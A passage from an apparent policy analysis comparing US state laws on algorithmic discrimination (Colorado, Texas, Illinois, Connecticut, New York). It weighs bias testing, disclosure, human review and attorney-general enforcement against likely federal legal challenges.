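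| Colorado's 2026 Act | Left to existing law | Not required | On request, if commercially reasonable | Attorney general |
| Texas HB 149 | Intent only | Not required, but can help a defence | None | Attorney general |
| Illinois employment law | Unintended effects count | Not required | None | State agency and individuals |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Left to existing law | Not required, but courts may consider it | None | Attorney general |
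| New York S. 1169-B (not enacted) | Reasonable care, including unintended effects | Required, with audits | Every decision | Attorney general, and probably individuals |

A new duty to prevent discrimination carries the most federal risk, because the Justice Department has already argued that such a duty violates equal protection. Texas's intent rule avoids that argument but adds little, since intentional discrimination in jobs, housing and credit was already illegal. Illinois's approach also covers rules like the one on employment gaps, which Texas's does not. The department's reasoning would threaten Illinois's approach too, but a court that accepted it there would cast doubt on decades of ordinary civil rights law, a much larger step than striking down one state's AI statute.

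Connecticut and California offer a way to encourage bias testing without requiring it. A company that can cite its tests in court has a reason to run them, and it will have trouble claiming that the state forced it to alter its model. But a company that finds a disparity and does nothing has created evidence for an applicant's case against it, so a cautious lawyer might advise against testing.

Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court when they require only plain facts, but they may not achieve much alone. Adam Klein, who represents workers, told Bloomberg that AI is now so common that a notice offers consumers little protection, though he thought information gathered over time could expose discriminatory systems. That would require notices specific enough to compare. A human resources association also complained at the New York hearing that unclear definitions in New York City's law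 on hiring software had led some employers to do more than the law required and others to delay using the software.

Human review is the provision least exposed to the federal arguments made so far. It does not compel a developer to speak or change a model, it does not require anyone to consider race or sex, and a company can limit it to one state's residents. But it is expensive. New York's requirement that a person review every decision would remove much of the reason to buy the software, and Colorado's "commercially reasonable" test may excuse the employers with the most applicants.

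Business groups fight hardest against letting individuals sue, so legislators usually let only the attorney general enforce the law. Colorado's case has shown a drawback of this approach. xAI had only one official to sue, and when Weiser agreed to a pause, the state lost its power to enforce the law against anyone. Such an agreement would not have stopped private lawsuits. Legislators have occasionally allowed those lawsuits despite the political opposition, as Oregon's did in its 2026 chatbot law.

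No combination of these provisions guarantees that a state will avoid conflict with the federal government, as the FTC's July criticism of Colorado showed. A state that drops a provision to satisfy federal officials does so without knowing what, if anything, it will get in return.
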